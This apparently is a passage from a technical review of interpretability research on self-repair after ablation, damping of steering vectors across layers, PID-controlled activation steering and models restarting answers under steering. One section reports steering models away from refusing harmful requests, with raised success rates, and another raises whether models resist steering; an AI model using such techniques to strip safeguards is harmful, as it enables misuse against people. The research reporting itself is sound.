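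Removing all the primary heads at once also finds backups that respond only when several primary heads are missing. Testing heads in pairs would miss these backups, and on this circuit it would take 567 forward passes over the prompts instead of 283.

### How well the second ablation finds backups

On the GPT-2 small circuit, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and tested whether their score, conditional co-ablation, could find the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had documented. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard attribution method on the intact model, a gradient method called AtP\*, reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect after the removal, without subtracting its effect in the intact model,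 gave 0.758.

Most of the predictive accuracy comes from comparing the two states. Taking the same before-and-after difference with AtP\* gave an ROC-AUC of 0.938. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of primary set. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth and in damage to the output. When they used 16 of these sets in place of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

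With only eight documented backups among 141 candidates, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place other heads near the top. Here, the top eight heads included just four of the documented backups, though some of the other four may be real compensators that nobody had labelled. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their intact outputs so that they couldn't respond, the margin fell by a further 0.90 logits. It fell by a further 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

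The intact model also contains more information about backups than the proof might suggest. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96, although this requires knowing what the heads are supposed to do. Both results are consistent with the proof, which covers completely dormant backups and measurements of effects and activations one component at a time. Real backups are partly active, and comparing components with each other reveals some of them.

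Gong and colleagues next tested whether the heads they found could repair an incomplete circuit. As in Wang and colleagues' completeness test, they removed the same heads, here the name movers, from the full model and from a smaller circuit. They measured how far the margin fell in each and called the difference incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. But the simpler ranking, which doesn't subtract the intact effect, reduced it to 0.18. Only one of that ranking's eight heads was a documented backup, so a circuit can evidently respond more like the full model without containing the right heads.

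The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests with four kinds of primary head, the score correlated only slightly with how much each head actually contributed to the repair. The rank correlation averaged 0.12, though it was positive in eleven of the twelve tests.

The researchers also tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They removed four heads that continue repeated sequences and the ten highest-scoring remaining heads. In every model this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones, by an average factor of 6.7. Choosing the ten heads with AtP\* gave an average factor of 6.9, so the new method had no overall advantage. A single Qwen model, with a factor of 22, accounts for much of both averages. Damage is also an imperfect test, because it doesn't distinguish heads that took over from heads that were important all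 along.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" for any unit with a negative γ, including units that don't oppose the right verdict in the intact model. This broad usage is largely why "opposition that was always there" and "a dormant backup that wakes up" sound incompatible. The values below come from their fitted lines for three units in Mistral.

| Unit | own | γ | Intact model (λ = +1) | Core signal removed (λ = 0) | Core signal reversed (λ = −1) |
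|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
| Layer 24, neuron 5072 | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | +0.028 |

The layer 31 neuron is a counterweight in the everyday sense, because it opposes the verdict, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens. Neuron 5072 is a relay, which supports the verdict less as that signal weakens. Neuron 4907 also counts as a counterweight, but it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the verdict once the core's signal is gone. It follows the same straight-line rule as the others, but its two terms happen to cancel at the normal dose, so anyone looking for dormant backups would call it one.

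The imaginary backup in the proof behaves the same way. If q can take values between 0 and 1, the backup contributes 1 − q. It is dormant in the intact model, where q = 1, and contributes half when half the primary signal is gone, so its response is proportional to the signal lost.

Real backups in GPT-2 small do something similar. Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter and, at each step, measured how much the margin fell when they ablated a documented backup. The average drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, 0.104 with them gone, and 0.076 with them at half strength, almost exactly halfway between the two. These averages cover eight heads and many prompts, so individual heads could still switch on at different points.

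In the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal in two of the three name movers and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven followed the straight-line rule, all with a negative γ. The copy-suppression head had the strongest response, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next. The researchers label five of the seven as backups, but one of those isn't on the original list of eight documented backups. Of those eight, four followed the rule, two showed no measurable response, and two could not respond because they were in the same layer as the altered heads.

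The two studies disagree about head 6 in layer 10, one of the two unresponsive heads. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear case of a dormant backup. Its direct effect on the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found a γ of −0.012, too close to zero to distinguish from no response, though they found a response in all ten heads with a different reference run. The two teams also altered different numbers of name movers and measured different effects. Turning down all three name movers in steps while tracking this head's total effect would probably settle the disagreement.

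Unlike any of the units in the table, a true switch would have no coupling to the primary signal at normal strength and would respond only after most of that signal had gone. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such a switch.

The difference matters when choosing how strongly to intervene. If compensation is proportional, a half-strength intervention loses about the same fraction of its effect as a full-strength one, so a researcher can measure that fraction and allow for it. If a backup switches on only when the intervention is strong, weak interventions work as expected but strong ones have less effect than expected, so tests at low strength would overstate how well strong interventions work.

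### Which compensators to remove

Removing every compensator along with the original component can have no added effect, or even backfire, when the compensators are counterweights. In the earlier toy case, deleting the component leaves a logit of 1.0 and also ends the counterweight's subtraction of 0.6, so deleting the counterweight as well changes nothing. In the backup version, however, removing both lowers the logit from 1.6 to 1.0.

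The layer 31 neuron in Mistral still lowers the margin by 0.39 when the core's signal is gone, so removing it too would undo part of an intervention meant to lower the margin. The units to remove are those that support the behaviour after the first ablation, which in the straight-line rule are those with a positive own value.

A counterweight instead needs to be held at its intact output. In the toy case that leaves 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the logit falls by the full 2.0. But the researcher has to run the unaltered model to find the intact output for each input, which is practical for an experiment but awkward for a lasting change to a model.

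Conditional co-ablation selects roughly the right components, because it picks those whose effect grows, and the effect of an ordinary counterweight shrinks. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect doesn't separate backups from counterweights. That ranking recovered the documented backups slightly better (0.971), but it also repeatedly placed the copy-suppression head among its top eight.

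### What joint removal achieves and costs

In GPT-2 small, removing only the eight documented backups lowers the margin by 0.30 logits, about as little as removing only the three name movers. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30 logits, far more than either removal alone. About half of the original margin remains, and the model still chooses the right name on 71% of prompts.

One round of removal is therefore not enough here. A researcher could add the new heads to the primary set and scan again, repeating until no remaining head gains importance or the damage to other abilities becomes too great. Gong and colleagues describe how to reuse the earlier measurements when repeating the scan, but they don't report how well repeated rounds would work.

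Compensators also respond to each other, which makes the final result hard to predict. Ahmad and colleagues found that the second of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small had a curved, hard-to-interpret response to the name movers. When they controlled the copy-suppression head as well as the name movers, the response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep, because the copy-suppression head had been masking most of it.

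A full scan took only about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single GPU. Identifying the primary set is harder. The researcher has to supply it, and mistakes in it carry over to the results. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Side effects on other text may be the main drawback. Heads do more than one job, so removing each additional head can damage something else. Gong and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions on unrelated text moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing the name movers and the documented backups gave 0.09, and removing the method's top eight heads gave 0.14. Removing random sets of eight gave 0.24, so the method's selection does less harm than random removal. These changes are still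 substantial for an edit that leaves the model answering most prompts correctly.

### Removing a direction instead of its carriers

The other option is to leave the components in place and remove what they write. If d is a direction of length 1 in the residual stream and h is the stream's current value, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

This subtracts the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. If three heads write 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along d, deleting the first head leaves 0.5, and a backup might then add another 0.4. Removing the direction leaves nothing along d, however many heads wrote to it. The researcher has to repeat the subtraction after every component that writes to the stream, or a later one could restore the signal. The researcher can also make the same change in the weights by removing the part of each output matrix that writes along d, and the matching part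 of the token embeddings and any biases.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives a little support for working at this level. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter model in which some MLP units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". The model used the features that these readable units track, but the units were individually redundant, so a researcher would learn little about whether a feature matters by deleting one of its units. The model has an unusual design, so the result may not carry over to standard ones.

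Removing a direction doesn't stop later components from responding. They still receive an altered stream, and a backup may carry the same information along a different direction. An experiment by Ahmad and colleagues illustrates this, although it adds a learned perturbation to attention and MLP outputs in every layer at once instead of removing a direction. Of 31 units that had opposed or not affected the verdict, 15 came to support it under this perturbation, under the original swap of the core neurons, and under both together. The perturbation reversed the average verdict on both true and false statements only in Qwen. Evidently, a network can still compensate when an intervention is spread across it.

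Removing a direction from the residual stream is also imprecise. Models appear to represent many more features than the stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and removing one removes part of others. Neither of the main studies compares this damage with the damage from removing a component and its backups.

A reasonable working rule is to remove a component together with the backups that support the behaviour without it, or to remove the relevant direction wherever components write it. So far, the evidence supports this rule only for getting a larger effect within one forward pass. Both teams measured the model's logits without having it generate text, and neither trained the altered model further to see whether the behaviour returned. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their account also explains partial recovery after unlearning.

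## How later layers shrink a steering push, and steering that corrects for it

Adding a signal to the residual stream has the same problem as removing one, because later layers receive an altered input and change their own outputs in response. In steering, these changes often shrink the push before it reaches the model's output.

### How a push fades with depth

Suppose a researcher adds 10v to the stream after layer 5, where v is a vector of length 1. Layer 6 takes the altered stream as input, and its output contains 2 units less of v than it would have without the push. Since layers add their outputs to the stream, 8 units of the push remain. If each of the next nine layers also removes 20% of the push that reaches it, 10 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 units are left.

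A researcher can measure this damping by running the model with and without the push, subtracting one residual stream from the other at each layer, and checking how much of the difference lies along v. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting the Disturbance*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and vectors for concepts such as betrayal and recursion. The part along v fell exponentially over the later layers, so each layer removed a roughly constant fraction of it. The angle between the steered and unsteered streams also shrank, but this is weaker evidence of damping because the stream grows longer with depth, and a push of fixed length therefore turns it less at each layer.

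A fading push can still affect other parts of the model. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention to that sentence more than to any other. In a version with ten sentences, the model identified the one that had received the vector with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% by chance. When the injection came at layer 11 or later, accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers attribute this partly to damping, but damping should weaken early injections more, because they pass through more of the layers that cause it. Their other explanation, that too few layers remain after a late injection to turn the signal into an answer, is more convincing.

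Later layers can undo a push almost completely when the input contradicts it. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds. The residual stream of these models tracks how much of the text is filled in. The researchers shifted this signal at layer 6 of LLaDA, one of these models, and read it at later layers with a probe, a small trained network. By the final blocks most of the shift was gone, although pushes towards extreme values persisted. Steering at layer 29 changed the model's confidence in the expected direction, while steering in shallow layers mostly did no better than adding a random vector.

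Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model recomputes this signal several times across its depth. It can do so because every layer can use the masked tokens in the input. A push towards a topic that the prompt neither supports nor rules out might survive better, but they did not test this.

### Adjacent layers write against each other

Layers also oppose one another when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the vector each layer adds to the stream and the vector the next layer adds. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further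 apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern develops during pretraining, and in OLMo 7B it appeared about a fifth of the way through.

To check that the next layer responds to the previous one, they scaled the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and the cosine changed almost linearly with the contribution's size. When they removed it, the cosine became positive, so the next layer was supplying some of what was missing. The response that damps an addition can therefore also look like self-repair after a removal.

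At larger sizes, the correction levelled off and began to weaken. Patrawala and colleagues put the onset at twice the normal size in one place and three times in another. Some levelling off is unavoidable because attention and MLPs read a normalised copy of the stream. That copy has a limited length, which limits how much they can write, however large the push. The researchers suggest this may explain why Templeton and colleagues had to amplify some SAE features to as much as ten times their highest observed value. This is plausible, but Patrawala and colleagues tested it only by scaling whole layer outputs, not by steering with features.

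They interpret the pattern as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. Their evidence comes from the next layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives its response to any small change in its input. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer completely cancels a change along that direction, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 means that the change grows by half. The fifty directions that made up most of the previous layer's contribution had eigenvalues clustered around these two values, which suggested that the correction was selective.

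### Why gated MLPs subtract what they read

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found a less selective cause. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes a gate value t and a signal s from the stream, then writes φ(t) × s along its output vector. The function φ is usually SiLU or GELU, which are slightly negative when t is negative, so a "closed" gate lets through a small, reversed copy of the signal.

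Suppose a neuron reads a signal of 2 along some direction and writes along the same direction. If its gate value is +1, SiLU is 0.73 and the neuron adds 1.46 along that direction. If the gate is closed, with a value of −1, SiLU is −0.27 and the neuron subtracts 0.54. At a typical token, 62% to 83% of the gates are closed. Depending on the model, 53% to 91% of the neurons in the middle layers write at least partly along the direction they read. Together, those with closed gates subtract a little of almost everything in the stream.

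To see how much this matters, Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the next layer's output along the previous layer's contribution v into three parts:

amount written along v, as a share of v's length = A + C − D

A is what attention writes along v. C is what the MLP would write along v if v were missing from its input, and D, the damping, is how much less it writes because v is there. Adjacent layers oppose each other when D is larger than A + C. The MLP would write C with or without an added steering vector, so how much the layer shrinks the vector depends on D and on any change in attention that the vector causes.

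In ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters, the next MLP cancelled 15% to 46% of the length of an average direction. On their own, the closed neurons that write along their reading direction cancelled 10% to 47% per layer. Their share can exceed the MLP's total because some open neurons amplify what they read.

The MLP damped the previous layer's contribution about as much as it damped other vectors. It damped that layer's output at a different token slightly more, and in nine of the ten models its damping of a random direction was within 9% of its damping of the previous layer's contribution. The output from another token also produced the two clusters of eigenvalues, so the clusters are not good evidence of selective correction. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan included attention, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B shrank the previous layer's contribution by about 34% and a random direction by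 about 31%.

Individual directions vary widely around these averages. Between a fifth and a third of directions grow instead of shrinking. In every gated model, at least 5% of directions lose 77% or more of their length in one MLP, and at least 5% grow by a third or more. A researcher therefore can't use the average to predict what will happen to a particular steering vector.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found causal evidence by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative part of the gate function to zero. The damping of the previous layer's contribution fell from 34% to about zero, and the cosine between adjacent layers went from −0.18 to +0.02. A control model trained on the same data with the usual function kept both effects. Removing the damping this way also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

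Damping may be weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs. One such model, OLMoE, had the weakest damping of the ten models, at 12%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, measured separately, did not damp the previous layer's contribution at all.

### Activation plateaus and feature directions

Experiments show an activation plateau, a range of small perturbations that hardly change later layers' activations. If every layer removed a fixed percentage of the push, the effect at the output would instead grow in proportion to the push. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used these plateaus to test whether models treat feature directions differently from other directions.

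In this theory, feature directions overlap, so each active feature produces faint false readings of others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress these false readings while letting real features through. A push along one feature should therefore leave the plateau sooner than an equally large push along a mixture of two.

Adding a vector usually changes the length of the stream as well as its direction. To separate the two, the researchers rotated the activation h towards a direction d, of length 1 and perpendicular to h:

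h′ = cos(α) h + sin(α) ‖h‖ d

At an angle α of 30°, the new vector keeps 87% of the original and gains a component along d half as long as h, but its total length stays the same. The main experiment made this change at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, on the last token of each of 30 five-token texts, and measured how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. The plateau ends at the angle where this movement passes a threshold, which was set for each pair of directions at half the largest movement that the weaker direction could produce by itself.

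They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions and fitted

(x₁/s₁)ᵖ + (x₂/s₂)ᵖ = 1

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each direction in the mixture when the plateau ends, and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts needed to end it when each direction is used alone. If p is 2, mixtures have no disadvantage. If both directions need the same amount s, an even mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times s. That is 1.05s when p is 2.3, and it approaches 1.41s as p grows.

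| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts with contrasting concepts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

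The results for contrasting concepts also held in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2. In a toy network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. The true features of a language model may therefore have a higher p than the directions researchers can currently find.

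This supports the theory, but the effect is small. At the median p of 2.3, an even mixture needs only about 5% more push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness rather than error correction. The result doesn't conflict with the unselective damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured in gated MLPs, because they used small perturbations and mostly measured across a single MLP, while the rotations here were large and passed through nearly the whole network.

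For steering, the differences between individual directions matter more. The researchers found that the most sensitive direction changed the model's output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive one. A well-chosen direction may therefore need far less strength than a poor one.

### When an edit grows instead

Some edits grow as they pass through the network. In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) weakened a direction associated with rechecking earlier work in Qwen reasoning models. They kept the text fixed, edited one layer at a time and compared the magnitude of the resulting change at the final layer with its magnitude at the edited layer. The change grew for 43 of 44 layers, and edits at earlier layers tended to grow more.

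This is compatible with the decay that Hahami and colleagues found, because they measured only the part of the change along the original direction. Suppose a push adds 10 units along v. By the final layer, only 2 of those units remain, but the push has also caused 15 units of change perpendicular to v. The total change is √(2² + 15²) ≈ 15.1, about 50% larger than the original push, even though 80% of the push along v is gone. A change can also grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the stream, because the stream grows too.

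Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed this conversion more closely. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a separate steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer after the injection, the change had almost the same direction on every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average change. The cosine then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the final layer.

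The change soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that worked best when trained at those later layers. Yet by the final layer, vectors from every injection point except the last layer had produced similar average changes (pairwise cosines of at least 0.75). The later layers had evidently converted the push into a different signal that still improved the model's answers. Training helps because it adjusts each vector according to its effect on the final answer, which already includes the later layers' response.

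Whether a push shrinks or grows thus depends partly on what a researcher measures, but also on the network and the input. A neuron that writes along its reading direction amplifies a push when its gate is open and subtracts from it when its gate is closed, so a vector can grow on one prompt and shrink on another. Later layers that use the feature can also turn it into new signals that increase the total change even as the original direction fades. If later layers can compute the feature's true value from the input, as with the masked tokens, they are likely to restore it.

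### Choosing the layer and the strength

Later layers shrink an early push more than a late one, but more of the network can use it. A late push keeps almost all its strength but can do little more than make certain tokens more or less likely. For example, the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement in accuracy. Vectors trained at most other layers performed about equally well, so the exact layer may matter less when a vector can be trained for it.

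Without such training, the researcher has to test the layers. Hu and colleagues tried each candidate layer at several strengths on 20 mathematics problems. They kept a layer only if stronger edits reduced rechecking more, even the weakest edit had some effect, and no edit made the model's output collapse into repetition. Only 14 of 44 layers passed in a 30-billion-parameter model, and 2 of 34 in an 8-billion-parameter one.

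The resulting method shortened the larger model's reasoning by 23.4%, with almost no change in accuracy, on 350 mathematics problems not used in this selection. But the procedure tests one layer at a time, so it can't show how edits in several layers will combine.

If damping leaves only a fraction r of a push, the researcher needs to make the push 1/r times as strong. If ten layers each remove 20%, it needs to be about nine times as strong. Saturation makes the effect of a given strength harder to predict. Suppose a layer removes 30% of a push but never more than 3 units. A push of 10 leaves 7, while a push of 20 leaves 17, so doubling the strength more than doubles what gets through. Combined with the plateau, this means weak steering may do almost nothing and slightly stronger steering may do far too much.

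Measurements with small pushes are therefore a poor guide to strong ones. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found a similar problem when they studied how models recover from prompts with deleted or misspelled words. They moved the hidden state from its value on the clean prompt toward its value on the damaged one. A linear approximation predicted the output well for a quarter of the distance. Over the full distance, the approximation failed badly when the model did not recover from the damaged prompt, with errors at the final layer six to eight times as large as when the model did recover.

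A strong push also weakens everything else in the stream. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the combined vector is √2 times as long as the original, so after normalisation the original content reaches the next layer at 71% of its usual size. If the push is three times as long as the stream, the original content falls to 32%. The model then has less access to the information it needs for grammar, facts and the user's question. This happens at every token where the researcher adds the vector, including those where the behaviour would not have arisen.

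Hu and colleagues avoid some of this by scaling down the part of the stream that already lies along their direction, instead of adding a fixed vector. The edit is small when the feature is weak, and it can't lengthen the stream. But it can only suppress a feature, not introduce one.

Another option is to spread the push over many layers. If each layer removes 20% of the push, a researcher can hold it at 5 units by adding 1 unit after every layer. A single push would have to start at about 47 units to leave 5 after ten layers. It is hard to know how much to add at each layer.

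### Steering with a feedback controller

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, base the push at each layer on the gap that remains there. They borrow PID control, which engineers use to keep a machine at a chosen temperature, speed or position, and treat successive layers as successive moments in time.

The researcher starts with two sets of prompts, for example toxic text and harmless text. At layer k, the error e(k) is the average activation on the harmless set minus the average activation on the toxic set. The push is then

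u(k) = Kₚe(k) + Kᵢ[e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + K_d[e(k) − e(k−1)]

The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up the errors at all earlier layers, so it keeps growing for as long as the activations fall short of the target. The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer and weakens the push when the error is falling quickly. The constants Kₚ, Kᵢ and K_d, called gains, set the strength of each term. According to Nguyen and colleagues, common steering methods that use the difference between two averages amount to using the proportional term alone.

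To see why a proportional push leaves an error, consider how the error passes through one layer:

e(k+1) = A[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

A describes how the layer transmits a small difference in its input, and w is a disturbance that covers what A leaves out, such as differences between prompts. Suppose there is only one direction, A is 1, and the disturbance adds 1 to the error at every layer. With Kₚ = 0.5, the push removes half of the error at each layer. Once the error has fallen to 2, the push removes 1 and the disturbance adds 1 back, so the error stays at 2. Even with Kₚ = 1, where the push removes the whole error at each layer, the disturbance adds an error of 1 by the next.

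An integral term can supply the missing push. The table starts with an error of 10 and compares proportional control with and without an integral term (Kᵢ = 0.1).

| Layer | Error, proportional only | Error, proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

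With the integral term, the error settles at zero once the errors add up to 10. The term then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 at every layer, exactly enough to cancel the disturbance. Before that, the large early errors make the push too strong and the activations overshoot the target. The derivative term is there to limit this overshoot.

In this model, the lasting error comes from what each layer adds to the gap between the two averages. Damping alone leaves no lasting error. If A is 0.8 and there is no disturbance, for example, the gap shrinks along with the push.

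Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term can cancel a steady disturbance only where the push can reach it, and only if the gains are small enough to keep the system stable. They tracked the error across the layers of a randomly initialised 150-layer model and of Qwen2.5-3B. In both, the error levelled off above zero with proportional control alone. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. The number of layers may still be a constraint, because the error in the example above takes about 16 layers to settle and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 32.

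The researchers use feedback only while computing the vectors. In the version they use for toxicity, they steer the training prompts at one layer before measuring the error at the next, so each new vector accounts for the effect of the earlier ones. The vectors then stay fixed. They correct for what happens to an average training prompt and do not adapt if the model damps the push unusually strongly on a new prompt.

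### What the PID benchmarks measure

In their main language test, Nguyen and colleagues compared PID steering with Mean-AcT, a proportional method that also computes its vectors one layer after another, on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table shows the percentage of completions that a trained classifier and a language model judge each rated toxic. It also shows perplexity on Wikipedia, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

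| Model and method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.23% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.09% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| Llama3-8B, PID | 0.72% | 4.36% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

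Most of the improvement comes from proportional steering. The further gain from PID is consistent across the table, but it is at most about as large as the variation between runs. The evidence is clearer in ratings from a second, larger judge model, where toxicity fell from 3.7% to 3.4% for Gemma and from 5.7% to 4.9% for Llama, which is more than the variation between runs. Both steering methods made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text and at answering exam questions.

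In a second test, the researchers steered models away from refusing harmful requests. Across five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, PID raised the success rate by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points compared with steering by the usual difference between averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate rose from 93.3% to 94.9%. So better control of activations also helps an attacker who has access to them.

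Neither benchmark tests whether the steering effect lasts. The measurements of error across layers come closest, since they show whether the correction lasts through one forward pass. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the effect holds over a long answer, in which a model may abandon an off-topic response and start again, or whether it survives further training. PID steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the added vectors gets the original behaviour back.

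## How a model returns to its course while writing

Later layers shrink the effect of an intervention within one forward pass. As a steered model writes, its earlier output also becomes part of its input, and the changes the steering caused in that text can weaken or strengthen the steering.

Suppose steering gives each new sentence a 60% chance of being off-topic, whatever came before. About 60% of the answer is then off-topic. Now keep the steering strength and the 60% chance after an on-topic sentence the same, but let the chance after an off-topic sentence vary. If it rises to 90%, because the model continues what it has started, the off-topic share settles at about 86%. If it falls to 30%, because the model tends to return to the question, the share settles at about 46%.

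### Restarts under steering

The best evidence that a model returns to its course comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they boosted one unrelated SAE feature on every token. They left out features that the question would normally activate, and abstract features, whose influence is hard to spot in text. For each remaining feature, they looked for the strength at which first attempts would average 30 points out of 100, compared with about 91 for unsteered answers.

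Of 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% contained a restart and 3.8% contained a restart that improved the answer. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in under 1%. No model restarted without steering. Four other judge models regraded 1,000 of the answers, and all ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. The behaviour doesn't depend on SAE features. When steered with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 answers.

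Recovery is often incomplete. In the example where steering turned a probability question towards body positions, the second attempt scored 75 but still brought in Snell's law, which describes how light bends. Restarts were most common just below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering causes little drift to correct, while stronger steering makes the model repeat itself.

These rates probably aren't typical of steering in general. The researchers steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 partly because resistance was easier to interpret there, and they chose the layer for the largest Gemma model because it produced more resistance. Five models from two families are too few to establish whether size, architecture or training explains the differences in resistance. The experiments used only harmless steering, so we don't know whether a model would resist steering towards dangerous content, or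 towards honesty, in the same way.

Because these rates count only open restarts, McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. It gave its highest-rated answers an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human gave the same answers an average of 3.3.

### Whether reading the text is enough

A model might restart its answer because it detects the steering or just because it reads the off-topic text it has written. To distinguish these causes, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic answers written under steering and had the same model continue them as its own, without steering.

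| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, given 500 off-topic characters | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, given 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, given 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, given 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, given no text | 2–3% | about 50% |

The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, so they excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

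Off-topic text alone can clearly cause a restart. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the steered model wrote its own text instead of continuing the same openings.

The second control tests whether the model stays on topic after a restart, while the steering is still on, only because its most recent sentences are on topic. The researchers took 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved, and scored three kinds of steered text for relevance. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7. Text that followed an on-topic opening, as long as the model's own corrected passage, scored 30.4. The corrected passages themselves scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

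McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be a more effective context than ordinary on-topic text, or that self-correction may activate another mechanism. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the correction had worked in all 447 answers, whereas the continuations in the other two conditions included failures.

A model may detect drift by comparing its text with what it had been about to write. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food". The model usually settles on a topic before writing its first word. When the researchers started its answer with a different topic, such as haggis, the model could often report that someone else had written the opening.

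They then replaced the keys and values stored at the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The model mostly stopped reporting that the opening was foreign. In the reverse experiment, they changed the stored request after the model had chosen its own topic, and the model reported that its own text was foreign. Its report evidently depends on comparing the request with the answer.

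The same comparison could explain the restarts. Steering that begins with the first token of the answer leaves the states stored at the question unchanged, so the model can still compare its text with them. Neither study tested this directly.

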